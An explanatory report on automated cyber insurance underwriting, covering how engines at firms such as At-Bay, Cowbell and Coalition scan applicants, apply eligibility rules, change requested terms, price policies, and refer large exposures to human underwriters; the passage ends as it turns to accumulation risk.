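# Automated cyber insurance underwriting: how decisions are made and when a person reviews them

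## What is cyber insurance underwriting, and how did it come to be automated?

Cyber insurance pays for losses that result when an organisation's computer systems are attacked, leak data or fail. Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to insure an applicant against such losses, at what price and on what terms. For most of the market's history, people did this work from application forms and, for larger clients, interviews. Some insurers now send small and midsize applicants first to an underwriting engine, which is software that applies rules and models to an application and returns a quote, a decline or a referral to a human underwriter or security specialist.

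### What a cyber policy covers

Cyber policies still vary between insurers, but their core cover has become similar. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a market study from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, divides that core into first-party and third-party cover. First-party cover reimburses the policyholder's own losses, including the cost of forensic investigators, customer notices and data restoration, ransom payments, and income lost while systems are down. Third-party cover applies to claims made by others, such as customers whose records leaked, or regulators where the law allows fines to be insured.

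Coverage of some other losses is less settled. Many policies cover losses from a supplier's outage only if they name that supplier. If an employee wires money to a fraudster, a separate crime policy may cover the loss, or the cyber policy may cover it up to a much lower limit. Insurers commonly exclude war, physical damage and the failure of infrastructure such as power grids.

A business can buy cyber insurance as a separate policy, which US regulators call a primary policy, or as an endorsement, a clause that adds a modest amount of cyber cover to another commercial policy. Larger buyers add excess policies, which start to pay once the primary policy's limit is used up.

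### What the underwriter decides, and on whose behalf

Every policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and a retention, which is the part of a loss the policyholder pays first. If a firm with a $1 million limit and a $10,000 retention suffers $142,000 of covered losses in a ransomware attack, the firm pays $10,000 and the insurer pays $132,000. (*Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer Chubb puts its average claim from small and midsize companies at about $142,000.) The underwriter sets the limit, the retention and the premium, and can also narrow the cover with exclusions or attach a contingency, which is a condition the applicant must meet before cover starts or soon after, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

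Applicants usually apply through a broker, who brings back quotes from insurers. The carrier is the licensed insurance company that takes on the risk. It may delegate underwriting to a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that underwrites and issues policies on the carrier's behalf within agreed limits. When the applicant accepts a quote, the carrier or its MGA binds the policy, meaning it puts the contract into force.

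Reinsurers, who insure the insurers, take on a large part of the risk. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, cites research that carriers passed roughly 50% to 65% of global cyber premium to reinsurers in 2022. Five reinsurers hold about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market. Reinsurers worry most about accumulation, the build-up of exposure to a single event that could cause losses under many policies, and they ask carriers for data on whole portfolios to control it. An underwriting engine's rules therefore have to satisfy reinsurers as well as the company that runs it.

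### Underwriting by form and interview

Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, date the start of the cyber insurance market to the mid-to-late 1990s. Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020), in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, describe in detail how underwriters came to work in it. They held a 90-minute focus group with UK-based cyber insurance professionals, recorded it and coded the transcript for themes. They report 12 participants, though the roles they list add up to 13, including three underwriters, two actuaries and two claims specialists. The insurer AXIS sponsored the research, and the team recruited participants through its own contacts. A single session cannot establish how common any practice was, but this one recorded what practitioners thought of their own data, which few researchers had asked them about.

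The participating underwriters began with basic business facts: turnover, headcount, sector, and whether the applicant held personal records. They used headcount to estimate roughly how large the firm's computer systems were and how many people an attacker might trick. They then looked at security: whether the firm had a chief information security officer, how it trained staff, how often it patched its software, how much it relied on outside providers, and what claims it had made before.

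Underwriters formed much of their judgement in conversation. A cyber training specialist in the group held that the "unquantifiable stuff" from interviews with a client's security chief mattered at least as much as anything measurable. An underwriter might notice that the answers were vague or described technology from some years back. Nurse and colleagues doubted that a computational model could easily capture this. Yet in the same session, a training specialist took nearly the opposite view, arguing that sector, turnover, number of employees and number of customers settle about 80% of the price, and that an underwriter who also knows whether the client has claimed before can reach a reasonable judgement. Nobody in the room tested either claim against losses. A machine could do most of the pricing from a few data fields if the second claim is near the truth, but it would lack important information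 if the first is.

The participants criticised their own forms. One question asked whether the applicant performs penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, "on a quarterly basis", and allowed only yes or no. A firm that tests every month may feel obliged to tick no. Brokers' standard forms focused on privacy, which is of little use for assessing a manufacturer. A ticked box also showed only that a control existed, not that it worked. A firm could truthfully report an automated training programme even if its staff failed more phishing tests each time.

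Competition weakened the process further. One underwriter thought a client that had not improved its security in the past year should pay more at renewal, because attackers' methods had advanced. Another replied that no insurer could do this, and the first conceded that a rival would offer the policy at last year's price.

### Why small policies could not pay for this work

Insurers assessed large applicants through meetings with their security chiefs, written reports and detailed presentations, but gave small applicants only a form. Participants told Nurse and colleagues that small applicants were too numerous to assess one by one and would buy elsewhere if scrutinised closely. A claims specialist said that too many questions put the applicant off, but "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you."

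Insurers wrote about $9.46 billion of US cyber premium in 2025, up 3.5% from 2024, according to the NAIC's latest report (October 2026), as cited by Hinton. That total includes some insurers domiciled abroad. Domestic insurers wrote $7.46 billion of it, nearly three times their 2020 figure, and had 5.84 million policies in force.

Most of those policies are endorsements, though sources disagree on the share. Hinton reports 62.8%, while Hemenway (2026), in *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*, reports nearly 53%. Hinton's figure fits the other data better. Endorsements made up 55.1% of policies in NAIC's count for 2024, and their number then grew by 53.8% while the total grew by 33%, so their share must have risen.

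Endorsements account for 3.9% of cyber insurance premium, or about $80 each if that share applies to the domestic total. Primary policies account for 63.7%, or about $2,300 each across the roughly 2.1 million policies implied by NAIC's counts. Losses and defence costs took 57% of primary premium in 2025, leaving just under $1,000 per policy for the broker's commission, reinsurance, overheads, profit and underwriting. The average includes the policies of very large companies, so the typical small firm presumably pays less. Having a specialist interview the applicant, with the interview written up and reviewed, would use up much of the remainder, and insurers must also underwrite applications that never become policies.

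### The spread of external scans

An external scan automatically examines an organisation's domains, servers and software from the public internet, without access to internal systems. Scans were already in use at the time of the focus group, whose members mentioned the rating firms BitSight and SecurityScorecard as sources of an independent view. A scan added to the documents insurers already had on a large client, and it could replace a visit to a small client, which insurers would not have made.

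Over the past decade, cyber underwriters have come to rely less on manual assessment and more on "outside-in" scans that take minutes, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems that draws lessons from cyber insurance. The paper attributes the change to new insurance technology firms and to partnerships with cloud providers, which already hold much of the information insurers want about a customer's security settings. Currat and colleagues note that Google Cloud, for instance, runs a programme that can send an assessment of a customer's cloud security directly to selected insurers.

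Scans appealed to insurers for reasons besides cost. An insurer can repeat a scan whenever it likes, whereas a questionnaire captures one moment in the year and depends on the applicant's understanding and honesty. Currat and colleagues add that insurers had little loss history to price from, which gave them reason to look for other evidence. But in 2020, underwriters said the further information they most wanted was about staff training and whether backups had been tested, neither of which a scan can detect from the public internet. Pain and Romanosky find that most insurers still have a limited view of their clients' internal security.

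Trout and colleagues conclude that scans let insurers write more cover for small and midsize firms, without replacing hands-on underwriting for large clients with complex risks. The first part is plausible, but the effect is limited because quicker quotes do little for firms that don't seek cover. Hinton reports an estimate that only 10% to 20% of small and midsize businesses buy cyber cover, and Currat and colleagues attribute the wider shortfall in cover more to weak demand than to weak supply.

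### How much is now quoted without a person

Sellers of automated cover publish similar-looking percentages that are not comparable. Cowbell's *API-based Quoting*, a 2026 brochure from a US cyber insurance seller, describes a service in which a broker's software sends applications straight to Cowbell's system. Applicants may have to answer as few as seven security questions, and the average quote comes back in seven seconds. Cowbell states that 96% of the codes in NAICS, the standard North American list of industries, are eligible for automatic quoting. This is a percentage of industry categories, so it doesn't measure the share of applicants who get an automatic quote. The excluded 4% of codes could contain many businesses or very few, and a firm in an eligible industry can still fail on other grounds, such as its revenue.

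Cowbell's second figure is harder to interpret. In its brochure, Cowbell tells brokers they can "instantly bind over 75% of submissions with bindable auto-quotes." This could mean that more than 75% of all submissions receive an automatic quote that the broker can bind immediately, or that more than 75% of the submissions with such a quote can be bound immediately. If 1,000 applications arrive and 800 get bindable automatic quotes, over 750 can be bound immediately on the first reading. On the second, the minimum is about 600, or 60% of the total, and it would be lower if fewer applications got quotes. Cowbell also promises an "instant underwriting decision on most submissions", but this doesn't settle the question because those decisions may include declines.

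At-Bay, which NAIC ranked seventh among US cyber insurance groups by domestic premium in 2024, advertises a 90% quote ratio for "in-appetite" submissions, meaning those from businesses it is willing to consider. It does not define its appetite alongside the figure or say how many submissions fall outside it. If a third did, the quote ratio for all submissions would be 60%. Elsewhere, At-Bay says that "most" submissions arriving through its software connection get automatic quotes.

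All of these figures come from the companies' own marketing, and they measure eligibility, quotes or the ability to bind, not the number of policies sold without human involvement. They are good evidence that automatic quoting has become routine at these two sellers, but they are little help in estimating how much of the market works this way.

### Three ways to divide the work

"Automated underwriting" can describe different arrangements. In one, software gives an underwriter the scan, the security rating and perhaps a suggested price, and the underwriter decides. Insurers still underwrite large corporate accounts roughly this way. In another, the software decides unless its rules refer the case to a person. Cowbell and At-Bay both describe this arrangement, with staff underwriters available for referrals and, at At-Bay, for larger risks.

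An engine can also decide every application without referring any to a person. An applicant who fails a rule is then declined or gets no quote, and nobody looks at the file. Neither Cowbell nor At-Bay describes its service this way. Some insurers may well handle endorsements like this, because an endorsement that earns $80 a year leaves so little money for review, but NAIC's figures do not cover how insurers underwrite endorsements.

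The same engine can refer some applicants to an underwriter and decline others automatically. By At-Bay's quote ratio, one in ten in-appetite submissions gets no quote, and the company does not specify whether those are referred or declined automatically. An error in a firm's scan can lead to a decline, and people at the insurer have a chance to notice it only if the submission is referred.

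## How does an automated engine turn a scan into a quote?

At-Bay publishes a guide for developers who connect a broker's software to its underwriting engine through an API, which lets two programs exchange data. A sample application in the guide contains only a company's name, address, domain name, industry code and revenue ($1 million), plus nine answers about the business and its security. It requests three quotes at once, for limits of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, each with a $5,000 retention. The engine then has to find the company's systems, scan them, combine the findings with the answers, apply eligibility rules, set the terms and price, and return a status.

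Not all insurers follow this order. According to Cowbell's 2024 developer instructions, its engine listed the products available to a company before the broker had sent any answers to security questions.

### What the broker enters

At-Bay first checks which broker represents the client. As part of this check, it blocks an application if another organisation with the same domain or street address applied in the previous 60 days. Two unrelated firms in one office building could presumably trigger the block.

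At-Bay's *Surplus Cyber*, another page of the guide, lists 28 questions, including follow-ups that appear only after certain answers. Some are optional, but At-Bay says answering them may make the price more accurate and a referral less likely. The questions cover sensitive business activities such as gambling and payment processing, the number of people whose data the applicant holds, backups, past losses above $10,000, and multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login.

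Several questions ask for a product's name. An applicant that uses a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote staff, must pick the product from a list and state whether it runs in the cloud or on the company's own equipment. At-Bay has reason to ask, because it found that firms running either of two VPN products themselves were 11 times as likely to make a claim as firms with a cloud VPN or none. Seymour and Woods (2024) cite this finding in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to US state regulators for the cyber insurance company Coalition. They caution that attackers may target such products because they are popular, which would make the brand a poor measure of how secure a product is.

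Coalition, a US MGA that now also has its own carrier, asks small firms for much less. According to *3 New Ways You Can Get to Bind Faster* (Woods, 2026), most US applicants with revenue under $25 million must answer two questions, about past and potential claims. Technology, healthcare and some hospitality firms get a few more. Questions about MFA and payment controls are optional, and brokers can answer them to seek a lower premium. Cowbell falls in between. Its product comparison lists four to seven questions for Prime 100, which is for first-time buyers with revenue up to $100 million, and 11 for Prime 250, which accepts firms with revenue up to $1 billion.

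At-Bay's list includes questions about how the applicant stores its backups and whether anyone can alter them, but none about whether a restore has ever worked or about staff training. These were the two gaps the underwriters in the 2020 focus group most wanted to fill. Cowbell's 2024 question set for its UK product covers both. The missing questions would be easy to add, so short forms are partly a commercial choice.

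A broker can get a price before the client has answered any questions. Sayata, a platform where brokers obtain quotes, describes these "presumption-based" quotes in its help page *What is quote firmness?* The platform fills in the security practices typical of similar businesses, and the client has to confirm those answers before the broker can bind the policy.

### Finding and scanning the applicant's systems

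Coalition says it uses an applicant's domain name to build a list of the applicant's systems. It looks for subdomains, which are addresses under the main domain, such as one for webmail. It reads DNS records, which link domain names to numerical internet addresses. It also checks current and old versions of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, since these can link a company to systems not mentioned on its main website. It searches ARIN, the registry of internet addresses for North America, for entries under the company's name, postal address or domain. Coalition acknowledges that each method can occasionally attribute someone else's system to the applicant.

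The platform then scans those systems for technology that may be vulnerable. Wilkinson (2021), in *One year at Coalition and counting*, describes this as scanning for open ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections, and matching the software behind them to known flaws. Coalition adds data from other sources, including databases of past breaches. The company stresses that the scan is not a penetration test. The scan can show that a remote-access login page exists and perhaps which product is behind it, but nobody tries to break in.

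Coalition wrote its account of asset discovery for existing policyholders, whom it scans monthly. The scan before a quote presumably uses the same methods but has to finish sooner. Insurers may do some of the work before an application arrives. Wilkinson describes Coalition scanning the entire internet, not just its applicants, and Recamara (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI-native underwriting system*, reports that Cowbell holds data on more than 55 million entities. An engine that looks up stored findings can respond faster than one that starts a new scan, but its data may be older. At-Bay's engine, by contrast, completes a scan of the domain before the quote is ready.

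Some applicants have no domain to scan. Coalition used to mark quotes for firms without a website as contingent until someone confirmed that no domain existed. Brokers can now attest to this in the application, which makes the quote active immediately unless there is another underwriting reason to hold it. For a small tradesman with no domain, the engine may use only the industry, the revenue and two answers about claims.

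### Eligibility rules

The engine next checks whether it may offer the product. According to Cowbell's product comparison, Prime 100 applicants must have had no earlier cyber loss. Prime 100 Pro, a broader version, is available to applicants with no open cyber losses and no claim above $50,000. These rules are fixed, so the same input always gives the same result.

Answers can also decide whether one part of the cover is available. Under Cowbell's 2024 instructions for Prime 250, cover for social engineering, in which a fraudster tricks staff into sending money, was available only to applicants that said they verified suppliers' bank accounts, authenticated requests to transfer funds, and stopped unauthorised employees from starting wire transfers.

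Rules like these depend heavily on the industry code. Coalition's head of underwriting complained in a 2023 article, *The Tremendous Opportunity (and Threat) of Artificial Intelligence*, that brokers frequently submit a wrong or overly broad industry. In At-Bay's sample application, the industry code, 713290, is for gambling businesses other than casinos, but the answer to the question that lists gambling is "None of the above". The sample data is made up, so it doesn't show how At-Bay's engine would treat a real mismatch. Neither At-Bay's question list nor Coalition's account of its scans covers what happens when a scan contradicts an answer, for example when an applicant reports no VPN but the scan finds one.

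### When the engine changes the terms

An applicant can pass the eligibility rules and still ask for terms the insurer will not offer. According to Cowbell's 2024 instructions for Prime 100, the engine then replaced the requested terms with permitted ones, so that the request would not come back as invalid, and returned a message giving the reason. Cowbell published the full list of these messages, so one can work out what particular applicants would have received. The list dates from April 2024 at the latest. Cowbell does not appear to have published a newer one, and it may have changed the amounts since.

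| Applicant | Requested | Quoted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, $30 million revenue | $2,500 retention | $5,000 retention; waiting period set to 12 | Revenue of $25–50 million; manufacturing code |
| Firm in an ordinary industry, $4 million revenue | $3 million limit | $2 million limit | Revenue below $5 million |
| School | $3 million limit, $5,000 retention | $1 million limit, $25,000 retention | Education code |

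The waiting period is the time a system must be down before the policy starts to pay for lost income. The 2024 message gives it as 12 with no unit, but Cowbell's newer comparison lists waiting periods of 6, 8, 12 or 24 hours for Prime 100, so 12 almost certainly means 12 hours. With that waiting period, a factory that stops for ten hours would collect nothing for the lost production.

Other rules on the list capped ransom payments at $1 million or $500,000 depending on the industry, limited social engineering cover for finance and insurance firms to $100,000, and removed cover for website content in industries that Cowbell considered risky. Several of these rules could apply to the same applicant.

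These rules raise the retention in steps. In most industries, a firm with revenue of $24.9 million could keep a $2,500 retention, while one with $25.1 million could not go below $5,000. The differences between industries were larger. The rule that gave the school a $25,000 retention applied to public administration and to every business with an education code, including driving schools. A business given one of these codes by mistake could therefore face a much higher retention.

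The Town of Canton, Connecticut, has published its Cowbell policy, which is consistent with these amounts. It has a $1 million limit and a $25,000 retention on many of its covers. But the policy is a Prime 250, and the town may have asked for those terms, so it doesn't confirm that the Prime 100 rules worked as listed.

Besides quoting, declining or referring, the engine can change the terms. This is easy to overlook because the broker asked for a quote and received one. If the school later suffers a $2 million loss, and the limit applies on top of the retention, the school pays $1 million itself instead of the $5,000 it would have paid on the terms it requested. A broker comparing premiums from several insurers has to notice that one of them is for less cover.

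### Calculating the price

Once the terms are settled, the engine can calculate a premium. The clearest public explanation of how a cyber insurer does this with technical data is *Cyber insurance and Data*, which Peterson, an actuary at the insurer Swiss Re Corporate Solutions, wrote with Coalition. The article describes the rating model that Coalition filed in Florida.

The model is a generalized linear model, a standard actuarial method that estimates how an outcome changes with several characteristics at once. Coalition combined ordinary characteristics, such as revenue and industry, with technology variables it collected itself. It used a statistical test to drop variables that added too little, and its security staff removed others whose link to risk they doubted. Coalition had too few policyholders to support many variables, so it added loss data from outside sources.

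An average loss is not enough to price a policy, because the retention and the limit decide how much of each loss the insurer pays. The model therefore estimates a whole distribution, meaning how likely a claim is to reach each possible size. If *d* is the retention, *l* the limit and *f(t)* the probability density of a loss of size *t* for this applicant, the insurer's average payment per claim is

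For a policy with deductible d and limit l, the insurer's expected payout is ∫ (t − d) f(t) dt, taken from d to d + l, plus l × the probability that the loss exceeds d + l. Here t is the size of the loss and f(t) is its probability density.

The first part covers losses that exceed the retention but don't use up the limit. The second covers losses large enough that the insurer pays the full limit.

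In an invented example, 70% of claims cost $20,000, 25% cost $150,000 and 5% cost $2 million. On the terms the school requested, the insurer would pay $15,000, $145,000 or $1,995,000, an average of $146,500 per claim. On the terms it received, the insurer would pay nothing, $125,000 or $1 million, an average of $81,250. If the chance of a claim in a year is 1.5%, the expected annual cost falls by about 45%, from about $2,200 to about $1,220, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. A premium in line with the risk should fall by a similar proportion, apart from the part that covers fixed expenses. Cowbell's list does not show what happened to the price.

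In this calculation, a scan finding would change the chance of a claim, the distribution of its size, or both. Peterson gives the number of personal records and whether Social Security numbers are encrypted as examples, but provides no figure for the effect of an exposed system or an overall security score.

### What public rate filings show

Filings with state regulators should contain such figures. Carriers that sell "admitted" policies in a US state are licensed there and generally file their rates with its regulator. For example, the California Department of Insurance's filing instructions (2025) require a complete rate manual with every rating factor and rule. The instructions are not specific to cyber insurance, but an admitted cyber carrier that used a scan score to set prices in California should have to include the score in its manual.

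A study of these filings by Romanosky and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), found that many cyber policies had a flat rate based on expected loss, while others used more elaborate equations. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) drew on all the cyber filings in California and excluded those whose price ignored revenue, industry and security controls, which left 26 pricing algorithms. For an information firm with $40 million of revenue, it put the premium at $3,630 and found discounts of up to 25%, or about $900. The study examined policyholders who might misstate their security to get a discount, so these discounts depended on what applicants reported, not on scan results.

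Both studies predate much of the move to external scans. Scores now affect prices at some insurers. For instance, according to an announcement carried by FF News, the insurer Measured offers discounts to firms with a high score from its partner, the rating company SecurityScorecard. However, no public filing appears to include a table that converts a given score into a specific premium.

Many products also fall outside the filing system. At-Bay's Surplus Cyber is a surplus lines policy, a type that insurers can generally sell without filing rates. Cowbell lists Prime 250 as non-admitted, though Prime 100 is admitted. Seymour and Woods told regulators in 2024 that many states let cyber insurers set rates without filing. They considered this appropriate because the technology changes so quickly, and they asked for faster approval in other states. Their argument has some merit, since a filing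 about last year's vulnerabilities would soon be out of date. But without filings, outsiders have few ways to check how much a scan finding costs an applicant.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

Insurers often describe fixed rules, statistical models and language models all as AI, which hides differences that matter when something goes wrong. A fixed rule either applies or doesn't, and a broker can see its effect by changing one input. A statistical model weighs many inputs together, so its errors are harder to trace to any one of them. A language model can misread text, for instance by mistaking a supplier's business for the applicant's.

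Fixed rules are the best documented of the three. Cowbell's Prime 100 list is the most detailed example, and At-Bay publishes the size limits above which it refers an application. Crowdfund Insider's *Insurtech* describes Cowbell's underwriting assistant, Moo, as applying a set of rules that changes as threats change, so Cowbell's 2024 list shows the rules only as they stood then.

Most of the evidence on statistical models comes from Coalition. Besides the Florida model, it includes a 2021 article in which Wilkinson reported that the company applied machine learning to scan results, licensed data and its own claims to decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. Wilkinson also reported that Coalition sometimes gave up accuracy to underwrite faster. At-Bay says that optional answers may improve pricing accuracy, which suggests that it has a model too, but its developer guide does not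 describe one.

Coalition adopted language models partly because ordinary software could not easily read many of its applications. In 2021, 40% arrived by email or chat, on many different brokers' forms. By November 2023, Coalition was using a language model to extract information from emailed applications and raise questions that the forms left unanswered. It also used language models to complete applicants' profiles from their website content before quoting. The article describing these uses also claims that "humans are always making the final decisions". This seems to conflict with the quotes that Coalition's platform now releases automatically, unless the claim refers only to emailed applications or counts writing the platform's rules as making the final decisions.

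Cowbell first used a language model to help underwriters review contracts. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cowbell Introduces Prime Tech with Cowbell Co-Pilot* describes a tool that highlights important clauses in a technology firm's agreements. In July 2026, Cowbell introduced OMNI, a system of AI agents that analyse an application and recommend both cover and price. OMNI is being used first for small surplus lines policies. Recamara reports that underwriters keep the final authority to approve, and that eligible quotes now take minutes, compared with days or weeks in conventional specialty insurance. Unlike Cowbell's seven-second quotes, OMNI's quotes require a person to approve each recommendation.

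### How fast the answer comes, and what it can be

At-Bay reports that 90% of its quotes are ready within 40 seconds, and Cowbell advertises an average of seven seconds. At Coalition, half of underwriting requests finish in about one minute and 99% in about three. The companies can't be ranked by these figures, because an average can hide a slow minority that a percentile would reveal, and each company may time different steps. At-Bay's time, for instance, includes producing the documents.

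Coalition also sends any request that is still unfinished after three minutes to "secondary review", regardless of the applicant's risk. Going by Coalition's figures, this would apply to about one request in a hundred. Coalition does not say whether a person carries out that review.

At-Bay's engine returns a quote that is either open, meaning the broker can bind it, or referred. The sample in At-Bay's *Overview of Quote Response* is an open quote for a company with $2 million in revenue. It offers a $1 million limit with a $2,500 retention for a $700 premium and a $100 security fee. Its one contingency is a signed copy of the application. A separate field records whether the scan found any red flags, which can add conditions.

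When an application sent through At-Bay's API gets no automatic quote, the engine refers it to an underwriter instead of declining it automatically, according to the company's undated *Integration Guide for Outstanding/Referred Quotes*. The underwriter then either quotes or declines, which may take up to 48 hours. At-Bay can also revoke an open quote, usually because information about the applicant has changed or an underwriter has decided to revoke it, according to its *Quote Statuses*.

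Cowbell's 2026 brochure mentions underwriters who handle referrals, but in 2024 answers for partners, the company described Prime 100 as a self-service product with no referral process, which "automatically issues or declines a quote." So at least one seller has used fully automatic decisions for a standalone policy, not just for cheap endorsements. With such a product, an applicant who doesn't qualify for the standard terms can only be offered different terms or declined.

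Cowbell's underwriters could review a Prime 250 applicant that the engine had rejected, but only if the broker chose to submit the case. The UK product gave brokers more help by including the reason for a decline in its response and letting them request an underwriter's review even when the engine had not referred the case.

The status also affects what an applicant can learn about its own scan. At-Bay lists a security report among the documents for an open quote, but only the application and a set of recommendations for a referred or declined application. A firm that loses its quote because of a server it doesn't own may therefore see less of the evidence than a firm that receives a quote.

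## Which exposures are too large for the engine to accept alone?

At-Bay's engine refers a cyber application to an underwriter if the firm has more than $100 million in revenue or wants a limit above $3 million, however good its security looks. Ceilings like these control exposure, which is how much the insurer could lose, regardless of how likely a loss is. A much smaller firm with ordinary security may therefore get a quote within 40 seconds, while a well-protected manufacturer with $150 million in revenue has to wait for an underwriter.

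### What the size measures capture

Revenue is a rough guide to the cost of an interruption. A firm with $100 million in annual revenue sells about $274,000 a day. If lost profit and continuing expenses come to 40% of sales, a ten-day stoppage would cost it about $1.1 million. The same stoppage would cost a firm with $5 million in revenue about $55,000. Larger firms also pay higher premiums, so the insurer can afford to have someone read the file.

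The limit matters because it caps what the insurer can pay, whatever the firm loses, but it applies only to that insurer's share. A firm could buy $3 million of cover automatically from one seller and an excess policy from another, and neither engine would treat the combined amount as large.

Revenue is a poor guide to how much personal data a firm holds. A wholesaler with high sales may hold few records, while a chain of clinics with a fraction of the revenue holds files on a million patients. At-Bay therefore asks whether the applicant holds personal, health or credit card information on more than 500,000 people. It also asks for the number of people and the kind of data, with separate options for Social Security numbers, payment cards and health records. If notification and credit monitoring cost $4 per person, a breach affecting 500,000 people would cost $2 million before any lawsuits.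 It is not clear from At-Bay's question list whether a "yes" leads to a referral, a higher price or a decline.

The type of business can reveal risks that the other measures miss. At-Bay asks about seven activities: adult content, cannabis, cryptocurrency, debt collection, gambling, payment processing and managed IT services. Cowbell's *Prime 100 Pro Appetite Guide* restricts four of these (adult entertainment, cannabis, cryptocurrency and gambling), along with data aggregators, online trading platforms, political organisations and social media. The reasons probably differ by activity. A cryptocurrency business can lose a lot in one theft, and an attacker who breaks into a managed IT provider may reach all of its clients. Cannabis is more likely listed for legal reasons than technical ones.

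Insurers use similar shortcuts for other kinds of cover. In *CoMeta Enhanced SME Modeling*, Grossman describes industry code and revenue as the two widely used variables in underwriting liability cover for small and midsize firms. Grossman works for Moody's, which sells a model built on those variables, but acknowledges that applications often lack reliable figures because most such firms don't publish them. An engine that compares revenue with a ceiling has the same problem, since it could pass a firm that is over the ceiling if a broker leaves a zero off the revenue.

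### The published ceilings

At-Bay and Cowbell publish enough information to compare several products. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers claims that a firm's technology product or service failed a customer. Miscellaneous professional liability covers mistakes in other professional services.

| Product | Highest limit | Highest revenue | What happens above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
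| At-Bay, cyber | $3 million | $100 million, for most industries | An underwriter reviews the application |
| At-Bay, tech E&O | $3 million | $25 million | An underwriter reviews the application |
| At-Bay, miscellaneous professional liability | $5 million | $100 million | An underwriter reviews the application |
| Cowbell, Prime 100 and Prime 100 Pro | $3 million | $100 million | The firm needs a different product |
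| Cowbell, Prime 250 | $5 million | $1 billion | The firm needs a different product |

At-Bay's figures are ceilings on automatic quotes, while Cowbell's are limits on who can buy the product. Cowbell's ceiling on automatic quotes is $100 million in revenue "across all products", according to its 2026 brochure, so a Prime 250 applicant with $400 million in revenue can buy the product but can't get an automatic quote.

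At-Bay doesn't explain its lower revenue ceiling for tech E&O, but it may reflect the risk that a faulty product harms many customers at once. Both companies set their main cyber ceilings at $3 million and $100 million. Nothing suggests that the risk jumps at $100 million. The matching ceilings could reflect similar terms from carriers and reinsurers, or competition for the same brokers.

### Products with no route to an underwriter

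Cowbell's Prime 100 had no referral process in 2024, so a firm could not ask a person at Cowbell for an exception to its ceiling. If a firm with $20 million in revenue wanted a $4 million limit, its broker would have had to apply for Prime 250, which did allow referral to an underwriter.

It's unclear whether this still holds for Prime 100. In its 2026 product comparison, Cowbell advertises "Instant Quoting and Binding" for Prime 100 and describes quotes for Prime 250 as subject to underwriting approval, which fits the older arrangement. But in its 2026 brochure, Cowbell promises underwriters "to handle any referrals" without naming the products they cover. Prime 100 probably remains mostly self-service, and Cowbell may since have added a way to appeal to a person.

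The documents also seem inconsistent about Prime 250, since the brochure advertises automatic quotes on all products and the comparison lists approval as a requirement. Both can be right if the engine produces a price and an underwriter approves it before the broker can bind. The brochure supports this reading, because it describes instant binding for Prime 250 through the API as "coming soon".

### Who sets the ceilings

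An MGA can bind only the policies that its carrier has authorised. Boost's *Quote States* shows how a platform can build this limit into its software. Boost lets partner companies sell insurance through its system, which marks a request "referral_needed" when it falls outside the partner's underwriting authority. Boost then reviews the request and makes it bindable or invalid. Requests that break the product's own rules become invalid without review. Boost's platform isn't specific to cyber insurance, but it shows that a referral may simply mean the partner lacks the authority to approve the request.

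Carriers and MGAs seldom publish the contracts that grant this permission, but Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates insure risks, has a model contract. Lloyd's Market Association's *Binding Authority Agreement (Multi-year)* (2015) sets the terms on which a coverholder, Lloyd's term for a firm such as an MGA, can bind policies for syndicates. It excludes coverholders based in the United States and Canada, so US contracts may differ.

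The parties fill in the figures in a schedule to the agreement, which states which types of business the coverholder may insure, where, up to what limit, with what retention and at what premium. Most of these terms are easy to write into an engine as fixed rules. If the schedule allows limits up to $3 million, an engine that binds a $4 million policy has exceeded the coverholder's authority, even if the policy is a good risk.

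Under other clauses, the coverholder may bind policies through an automated online system only if the underwriters have agreed in writing to its use. The underwriters must also approve application forms in advance, so the coverholder could not drop security questions on its own to speed up quotes. They can inspect the coverholder's electronic systems, and the coverholder must keep its records for at least seven years.

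The contract has stricter rules for changes in staff than for changes in software. It names the individuals who may bind policies, and the coverholder must promptly report when one of them leaves. The clause on automated systems requires agreement to the use of a system but does not mention later changes to its rules or models. Under that clause, a coverholder could presumably replace its pricing model without new consent, as long as the results still followed the schedule.

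Lloyd's *Intermediaries* lists who can receive authority to write insurance for a syndicate, including the staff of the firm that manages the syndicate, other insurers under certain contracts, and approved coverholders. All of those listed are people or organisations, so an engine always acts under the authority of a person or organisation. Coverholders generally can't pass their authority on to another firm. Before approving a coverholder, Lloyd's considers its finances, the competence of its staff and its controls over underwriting risk.

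Reinsurance can impose a lower ceiling than the carrier would choose. Under a reinsurance treaty, the reinsurer automatically shares in every policy that meets agreed terms, which often include a maximum policy limit. Suppose a treaty covers half of every loss on policies with limits up to $3 million. A carrier that issues a $5 million policy bears the whole loss unless it negotiates separate reinsurance for that policy, which takes too long for an engine that quotes in seconds. Cowbell names Munich Re, Zurich Re, Renaissance Re and Arch Re among its reinsurers, but its brochure gives no treaty terms.

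Insurers also limit what each underwriter can approve. As an invented example, a junior underwriter might approve policy limits up to $5 million and a senior one up to $10 million, with anything larger going to a committee or the carrier. The first person who reads a referral may therefore have to pass it to someone more senior. An engine's ceiling works like the lowest level in this hierarchy.

At-Bay and Cowbell do not explain which of these constraints determined their ceilings. Either company could also have chosen a ceiling below its authority, for example by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake.

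### When small policies add up to a large exposure

Per-policy ceilings do not stop an insurer from taking on too much of the same risk. Suppose an engine has issued 2,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit, to applicants who all passed the checks and all use the same software provider. An attacker then compromises the provider, and 5% of the policyholders make claims that average $200,000. The insurer owes $20 million on 100 claims.

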